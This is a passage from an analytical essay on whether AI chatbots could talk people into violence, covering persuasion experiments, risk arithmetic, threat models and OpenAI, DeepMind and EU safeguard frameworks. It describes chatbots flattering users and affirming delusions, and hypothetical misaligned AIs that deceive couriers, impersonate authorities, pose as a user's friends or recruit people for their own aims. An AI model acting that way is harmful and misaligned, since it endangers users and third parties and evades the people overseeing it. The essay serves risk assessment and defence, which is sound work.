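Then 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot designed to be either flattering or frank. People who talked to the flattering one were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship, by about half a point. The effects were larger among people who only read about an imaginary quarrel, which suggests that such scenarios exaggerate the effects of flattery in real ones. Participants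 also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing how one person treats another. The flattering chatbot hardened people against someone they knew just by agreeing with them, without proposing anything. But the researchers measured what people said they were willing to do, and did not check whether anyone apologised. They also compared the flattering chatbot with a frank one rather than with no chatbot. The frank chatbot was more likely to bring up the other person's point of view, so part of the difference may come from the good it did.

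### Longer relationships

Nearly all these conversations took less than 15 minutes, while Nielsen had years with Hardrup and Chail exchanged thousands of messages with Sarai. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to such prolonged contact by having 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, and adjusted its internal activity directly to make it warmer or colder. The warm versions told jokes, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user.

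People who talked to the warm versions became more attached. On a 100-point scale, their sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher, their sense of being understood was 10 points higher, and their reliance on the AI, which included acting on its advice, was about 3 points higher. The subject of the conversations affected reliance more than warmth did. Reliance was almost 9 points higher among people assigned to talk about emotional matters than among those who discussed politics. Moderate warmth had a stronger effect than extreme warmth. People initially found the warm versions more engaging, but most of this difference disappeared over time, even as sadness at parting grew.

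A chatbot can therefore create the kind of bond that was present in all the hypnosis cases, though the bond was only weak on average after four weeks. The experimenters did not use it to ask for anything objectionable, and we do not know whether the most attached users would have agreed to more than the others.

Observational studies can cover longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Companionship with the chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. However, lonely people may choose such companions in the first place, and most of the original users did not answer the second survey. Isolation could make someone easier to influence, but the study did not test this.

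### From a changed opinion to a violent act

Only one of these experiments measured attitudes to violence. Within days of the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, Costello, Rabb and colleagues recruited Americans who believed conspiracy theories about it (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 2026). A chatbot tried to argue them out of these beliefs, and lowered their confidence by about 7 points out of 100 compared with people who had chatted about something else. Average support for political violence was 12.1 among those the chatbot had argued with and 12.0 among the others.

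That support was already close to the bottom of the scale, so the chatbot had little room to lower it. Researchers did not ask the chatbot to try raising support, although the scale left plenty of room for that. Still, the result again shows that a conversation can change one belief without changing a related attitude.

Approving of violence is also much easier than committing it. A person can sign a petition in a minute without losing anything, but someone who plans an attack has to get a weapon, keep to his intention for days or weeks, and face a living victim and the prospect of prison or death. He can change his mind at any of these stages, as Chail did in the castle grounds, so a chatbot's effect would have to last through all of them or be renewed each time.

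The numbers do not carry over either. In the die experiment, GPT-J's advice raised the share of people claiming a six from 20.7% to 32.4%, or by about 12 percentage points. Nobody would conclude that similar advice could turn 12 in every 100 readers into killers. It would be a little more reasonable to assume that advice multiplies the odds of an act by the same factor:

(0.324/0.676) ÷ (0.207/0.793) ≈ 1.8

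There is no good reason to expect the same factor of 1.8 for violence. It could be close to 1, because most people resist killing far more strongly than they resist telling a small lie, or much higher among people who are already wavering. If the factor were 1.8 and one person in a million would commit some violent act anyway, it would add 0.8 cases per million, or eight among ten million users.

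Testing whether AI can persuade people to commit violence would require trying to make them violent, which no ethics committee would allow. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds, supplements and charities to avoid causing real harm, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately kept to fairly minor quarrels. *The Hidden Puppet Master*, a 2026 study of manipulative dialogues with 1,035 people, warns that such tests may underestimate manipulation where more is at stake. They could also overestimate it, since people may give way easily on questions that don't matter to them.

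Even without the ethical problem, the experiment would have to be enormous. Suppose a chatbot doubled the rate of some violent act from 1 to 2 in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance, researchers would need this many people in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

The largest persuasion study had about a third of that number in all its groups combined. Researchers could use fewer participants if they recruited people already close to violence, but these are the people it would be least ethical to expose to encouragement.

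A staged act would not solve the problem, because its demand characteristics would reassure volunteers just as they reassured Orne's students in Sydney.

### Whether simulated users can fill the gap

Researchers could have language models play the users, since nobody is hurt when one AI tries to talk another into a murder. This works well for studying what the persuader writes, just as the Stanford tests studied chatbots' replies to psychotic symptoms.

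Even then, the results depend on how realistic the simulated user is. In Akbulut and colleagues' simulated conversations, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often than it did with real people, probably because the simulated users behaved differently.

Simulating how a person would respond is much harder. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared simulated participants with matched real ones. The simulated participants changed their opinions as people do only when the researchers had given them realistic opinions to start with. A survey can provide these for a political debate. For a man who might attack his family, the starting point would include how strongly he resists the idea, which is the thing in doubt.

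Simulations of Milgram's experiment give little reason to think that AI models can stand in for human participants. *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) gave models different personalities and put them in the teacher's place. GPT-4o in its most agreeable form stopped at an average shock level of under 6, compared with about 29 when it had no assigned personality. The study concluded that none of the models behaved in line with their assigned personalities. Some runs also ended because GPT-4o's safety training made it refuse, which is not evidence of what a human teacher would do. Milgram's experiment is so famous that the models had probably learned its results from their training text as well. Newer models may play their parts better, but their training text will also include accounts of the experiment.

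*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews how researchers check whether simulated participants are realistic. Some ask people to tell simulated answers from real ones, and others compare the results with a theory or with what experts expect. A simulated killer could pass all of these checks by being a convincing character, since novels and court reports describe many killers. To find out whether he gives in to a chatbot as often as a real person would, researchers would need to run the same experiment on real people, which they are not allowed to do.

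## What the record implies for AI threat models

No experiment has measured how often an AI talks people into violence, so anyone planning for that danger has to reason from past cases. An AI could lead people to violence in at least five ways. It could override a person's will, deceive people about what their act does, pose as a legitimate authority, build a long relationship with one vulnerable user, or search a large population for the few people who are already willing. There is almost no evidence that words can override a person's will, but there is much better evidence for some of the other ways.

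### Whose aim the words serve

Each of these could serve a human's aim, the AI's own aim or nobody's. A terrorist recruiter might use a chatbot to write to ten thousand sympathisers. A misaligned model, one whose aims differ from what its developers intended, might target someone who obstructs those aims. A chatbot might agree with a paranoid man night after night, although neither he nor its makers wanted anyone to die.

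OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for its most dangerous models, lists separate safeguards for the first two situations. Against a malicious user, OpenAI can train the model to refuse, monitor its use and restrict access. Against a misaligned model, it can try to show that the model cannot carry out the harm alone, reliably follows human values or instructions, or has no channel through which to act.

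Harm that nobody intended fits this division poorly. Soelberg was not trying to misuse ChatGPT when he asked whether someone was poisoning him, and ChatGPT could agree with him without having a plan of its own. One could call a chatbot that affirms a delusion misaligned, since its makers don't want it to do that, but a developer looking for a scheming model could easily miss one that is merely too agreeable.

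The chatbot cases so far appear to involve unintended harm or practical help with a user's plan. Even the Gavalas complaint, which alleges that Gemini proposed the violence, does not establish that the program was pursuing a goal outside the story.

### An AI that can override anyone's will

This threat model is right only if words can make an arbitrary person do something they understand, do not want to do and could safely refuse. OpenAI once included a similar threat model in its rules. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) reserved the highest level of persuasion risk for an AI model that could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their natural interest. The framework described such a model as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets.

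Persuading people to act against their own interest is much easier than persuading them to commit murder, though. A model that could talk nearly everyone into a ruinous investment would meet OpenAI's definition but might still be unable to make any of them hurt a child.

The closest human case to an AI that could talk anyone into a crime is Nielsen's influence over Hardrup, but the resemblance is weak. Hardrup was depressed, had a violent past and believed a spirit would damn him if he disobeyed. Nielsen also had years to work on him in a shared cell. Most people have none of these weaknesses, and few speakers get years of such close contact with a listener.

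The main objection to AI threat models that rely on verbal coercion is that nobody has ever demonstrated such coercion. Orne and Evans's results in Sydney undercut the old claims for hypnosis, but they are weaker evidence about a future AI, which might be more persuasive than any hypnotist.

### Lies about the act and about who is asking

Deceiving people about what they are doing takes far less persuasive skill than getting them to do harm knowingly. The act has to look harmless, and the person must have no easy way to check it beforehand. The closest example is the killing of Kim Jong-nam, if the two women involved were telling the truth when they said they thought it was a prank. An AI could try something similar by hiring couriers online, paying one to collect a package and another to leave it in a building. Neither courier would have to be cruel or suggestible.

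Deception may be worth more to an AI with its own aim than to an ordinary murderer. A human who can obtain the poison and arrange the scene hardly needs a duped stranger, because he can carry the package himself if he accepts the risk. A program without a body needs a person to carry it. But somebody still has to make those preparations, and every extra courier might open the package or call the police.

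Posing as an authority works only if the listener already respects the role and the request seems to fit it. It works better when the listener cannot check quickly and someone on the spot can enforce the instructions. The hoax calls to fast-food restaurants met all these conditions. The caller took ten years to find his victims, but software could make hundreds of calls in an afternoon.

This method fails when someone recognises the fraud, as the maintenance worker in Kentucky did. Thousands of calls would also attract attention, and employers would warn their staff. These problems would hinder a long campaign much more than a single call in an emergency, when nobody has time to ring back.

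Verifying an authority doesn't protect people from harmful orders if the authority is real. Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of a warehouse and the AI orders a worker to switch off a safety alarm. If the worker checks with head office, they will be told that the AI does give the orders. Milgram's subjects were in much the same position, since the laboratory was at Yale and the man giving the orders worked there.

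### Long relationships and large populations

The long relationship requires a person who is already ill, isolated or in despair, and weeks or months of contact with little influence from other people. It also requires replies that encourage harm. Among human cases, Nielsen and Hardrup match it best. Soelberg and Gavalas are the obvious chatbot cases, although the evidence about both is incomplete. Unlike most of the other threat models, this one can occur without anybody intending harm.

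In Soelberg's case, worsening illness could have produced both the long conversations and the violence. The chatbot may still have done harm, because illness and encouragement can both contribute to the same killing.

An AI that searches for willing people needs to reach a large number of people and recognise the few who are close to acting. It then has to give them something, such as a target, a method or permission. Islamic State's remote guides did this with human labour. The persuasion experiments also fit this pattern, since the chatbot that collected petition signatures got them mainly from people who already supported the cause.

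Many of the people such a search finds might have acted anyway, and contacting them can alert the police to them. Most of the guided plots failed. An AI recruiter with a thousand contacts would probably be talking to several informers. Unlike a human recruiter in Syria, it might also run on a company's servers, where staff could read every message.

People who are angry, deluded or planning an attack open public chatbots themselves, so a flaw in a chatbot's replies reaches some of them without anyone having to find or select them.

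### How many extra acts to expect

For a product with hundreds of millions of users, the expected number is:

extra acts = users × share vulnerable × share exposed × added risk

"Exposed" here means that the chatbot actually encourages the harm or supports the belief behind it. Added risk is measured here over a year.

There are published figures for the first two factors. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu, of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that the company's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Multiplying the two gives about 560,000 people, as The Decoder also calculated.

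That number is rough. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can greatly change the result. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, so some of the 560,000 may not be ill. Other users may be psychotic and never mention anything that the detection system would catch. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed possibly heightened attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

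Nobody knows the other two factors, so the table uses invented values for them and treats the weekly 560,000 as a group of constant size.

| | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 560,000 | 560,000 | 560,000 |
| Share whose dangerous beliefs the chatbot supports | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Added risk of killing someone, per exposed person per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
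| Expected extra killings per year | 0.056 | 5.6 | 280 |

The results range from one extra killing in about eighteen years to 280 a year. Better counts of users would barely narrow this range, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from what the chatbot writes to ill people and how its replies affect them. The chatbot could even lower the risk if it calms more people than it agitates.

### Why a list of incidents cannot supply the missing number

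It is tempting to estimate the added risk by counting killers who used a chatbot. But some users will commit murder whatever the chatbot does. Take a homicide rate of 5 per 100,000 people a year, a round figure near recent rates for the United States and the world, and assume one killer per victim. If 800 million users killed at that rate, there would be:

800,000,000 × 5/100,000 = 40,000 killings a year

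ChatGPT users differ from the general population in age, income and country, so the true figure could be well below this. Even at a tenth of the rate, there would be 4,000, far more than the ten homicides in under two years that people have accused ChatGPT of abetting.

The same is true within the smaller group. At the ordinary rate, 560,000 people would commit 28 killings a year without any influence from a chatbot, and people experiencing psychosis probably kill more often than average. Under the middle guess, the chatbot would raise the total from 28 to about 34. Chance alone would normally change the total by about five from year to year, so one year's count could not reliably reveal the increase, even if it included every killing in the group.

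The list of accusations is not a complete count either. It includes a case only if someone searched the killer's phone, found the chats and made them public. It leaves out killings where nobody checked for chats and killings that a chatbot prevented, so it can't show whether chatbots cause more killings than they prevent.

None of this shows that the chatbot was blameless in a particular case. The 40,000 hypothetical killers only had the app, whereas the plaintiffs in the lawsuits object to specific replies. But to estimate how often such replies are followed by harm, one would need to know how many similar people received similar replies and hurt nobody.

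### Could an AI exceed every human persuader?

Every speaker in the older cases was human, so those cases can't establish the limits of persuasion by machines. An AI never gets tired, can answer at any hour, may know a user's secrets and can run in many copies at once. OpenAI's 2023 rules also stressed that a model can produce content as persuasive as its abilities allow at almost no cost.

These advantages would remove some of the limits on earlier speakers. Living in one cell limited how many people Nielsen could reach, and Charcot thought criminal hypnosis impractical partly because suitable subjects were rare and needed long training. An AI could maintain a thousand such relationships and lose little if most of them failed. Because it is always available, it could also explain away each new doubt, whereas the hoax caller had to stay on the line for hours to do so.

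Many copies of one AI could pose as a user's whole circle of friends, all agreeing with the user, which a single persuader could not do. Most of Milgram's subjects refused to continue once two fellow teachers had rebelled, but a person whose online friends are all the same program might never meet anyone who objects. This seems a more serious danger than one very eloquent chatbot.

The effect of personal data on persuasion is harder to judge. In the largest persuasion experiment, basic details about listeners, such as their age and politics, barely made the models more persuasive. But someone who confides their fears to an AI companion every night for a year gives it far more information than that, and no one has tested what it could do with it.

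Other limits depend on the listener, who may find killing abhorrent no matter how patient the speaker is, and who has to stay committed through every stage of an attack. Running more copies helps an AI find people for whom these obstacles are low, but it doesn't lower them for everyone else.

Sufficiently persuasive words might overcome these obstacles too, but an AI would need to learn which words work. It can practise changing opinions, raising donations and increasing time spent in the app, because it quickly sees whether it has succeeded. It has very few examples of words alone leading someone to kill, and cannot easily collect more without somebody noticing. Practice on milder goals may not carry over, since the chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures.

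This argument does not rule out superhuman persuasion, because an AI might still work out from its general knowledge of people what it could never practise. But the most plausible way for it to become better than human persuaders at causing violence is to change what people believe about the victim or the act. Deception and long relationships would then become more dangerous well before anyone had to worry about an AI that could command any person it chose.

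### What the companies' thresholds cover

OpenAI's 2023 rules had four levels of persuasion risk, and allowed the company to release a model only if safeguards kept it at "medium" or below. "Medium" meant about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a random person. "High" meant as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", which is vague. Under those rules, OpenAI would have had to decide what that phrase meant after the experiment in which AI models, including GPT-5.4, beat elite debaters.

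In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would no longer track persuasion as a risk category under the framework. It would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The framework now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI held that persuasion did not meet the criteria and that many of the problems it raises need solutions from society as a whole. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

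OpenAI applied its own criteria reasonably. Persuading people one at a time rarely kills thousands, and fraud and incitement existed long before AI. But the criteria are poorly suited to harm spread across many separate cases. Under the high guess above, a chatbot would cause 280 killings a year and still fall far short of "severe".

In May 2026 OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. The document defines manipulation mostly in terms of influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Its general standard for severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so 280 separate killings would not meet it either. Manipulation is the only one of the document's four risk categories without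 defined tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The older framework "remains the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. These additions are more relevant to Soelberg's case than anything in the two frameworks, but OpenAI did not announce a score at which a model would be too dangerous to release.

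Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) does set a threshold, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company measures this harm against a world without generative AI, which is the right sort of comparison for added risk. It also calls the threshold exploratory.

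Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework introduced a lower type of threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. The company uses it for weapons such as biological agents and for misaligned models, but has not yet extended it to manipulation, where it might cover scattered violence. The company largely decides for itself whether a model has crossed any of these thresholds. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, criticises this reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

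DeepMind treats manipulation as misuse by a human. Its researchers also measure how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds (Google DeepMind, 2026). Frequency matters for unintended harm because a weak manipulator that tries constantly may hurt more people than a strong one that never tries.

Neither company has a clear threshold for an AI that recruits people for its own ends. OpenAI comes closest by defining loss of control to include autonomous conduct that would be murder or assault if a human did it. But its tiers for that risk describe how well a model works alone, deceives and escapes detection, and don't mention whether it can get people to act for it. The 2025 framework does mention tricking people as part of a long plan, in a category that OpenAI is still researching.

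### European rules

The European Union's code of practice tells developers of the most capable general-purpose models how to manage risks under the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines this as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed either at very many people at once or at those who make especially important decisions. It stresses long exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

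This definition would cover an AI that searched millions of people for recruits. It would not easily cover a chatbot that drifts into one man's delusion, because nobody is acting strategically and the person affected is a private individual rather than a population or a government minister. But companies that follow the code must also look for other risks, and its examples include public mental health and radicalising content, so a developer that took this seriously would have to consider people like Soelberg.

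Article 5 of the AI Act instead bans certain practices outright. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban on manipulation applies when an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and the result must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Harm to someone else also counts, including a user's victim.

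This is close to the definition of verbal coercion used here, including the comparison with what the person would have done otherwise. The law's preamble refers to techniques that people "are not able to control or resist", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Lawmakers did not have to settle whether any such technique exists, because the ban also covers ordinary deception.

The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company can break it without intending to manipulate anyone. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Commission's guidelines make an exception for incidental effects if the provider took suitable precautions. The guidelines also exempt misleading answers that a model makes up by mistake, if the company has warned users about them. A company accused over a case like Soelberg's would probably rely on both exceptions. Regulators would then have to show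 that persistent agreement with a delusion is a manipulative technique rather than a series of errors.

A second ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Someone with a psychotic illness may qualify as disabled, but someone who is only lonely or grieving does not, although the general ban on manipulation could still protect them.

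### Which safeguards fit which danger

The best protection against lies about an act or an authority is a check that doesn't depend on the speaker. A restaurant can tell its staff that police never order searches by telephone and that they should hang up and call the station. A courier firm can refuse sealed packages from customers it cannot identify. Such rules protect people whether the liar is a human, a criminal's AI or an AI with its own aim. They also work when a criminal runs a model on his own computer, where no company can close his account.

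An AI with its own aim needs a way to reach people as well as the words to influence them. Developers can restrict its ability to place calls, hire workers or spend money, and require human approval for these actions. This corresponds to OpenAI's idea of denying a misaligned model the channels through which it could cause harm. These restrictions don't protect someone already talking to the chatbot, because the AI can reach them through the conversation.

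Reducing the risk from long relationships requires changing the chatbot's replies. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to affirm unfounded beliefs in conversations that suggest delusion. In its example, a user says that planes are stealing his thoughts, and the chatbot acknowledges his fear but tells him that no aircraft can do this. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. If those replies are the ones that lead to violence, the same reduction would lower the middle guess from 5.6 extra killings a year to about 2.

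The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and they judged what it wrote, not what its users did next, so the added risk is unknown. Reducing exposure is still sensible, because there is little downside to stopping a chatbot from telling frightened people delusional things, such as that their mothers are spies. Checking users' identities or blocking questions about weapons would not have stopped the replies that fed Soelberg's delusion.

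An AI that could override anyone's will would defeat most of these safeguards, because even a warned and healthy person would obey it. Developers would have to keep such a model away from the public. On present evidence, it would be a mistake to design mainly for this case and neglect the vulnerable users already talking to chatbots. But developers should watch for it. An early sign would be well-documented cases of healthy, informed people doing for an AI what they had firmly refused to do for anyone else. Companies are more likely to find such cases in real use than in a test before release. In July 2026, the EU's AI Office discussed using real-world data to complement such tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

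Companies can monitor conversations, close accounts and call the police to stop recruiters and users who arrive with a plan, but monitoring produces many false alarms. Suppose one user in a million is preparing an attack, and a monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. With 800 million users, it would flag 720 attackers and about 800,000 innocent people, or about one attacker in every 1,100 flagged accounts. Reporting every flagged account to the police would make the real threats harder to find and discourage disturbed people from confiding in anyone.

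So people have to read the flagged conversations and decide which ones to report, as OpenAI had to decide about Van Rootselaar's account.
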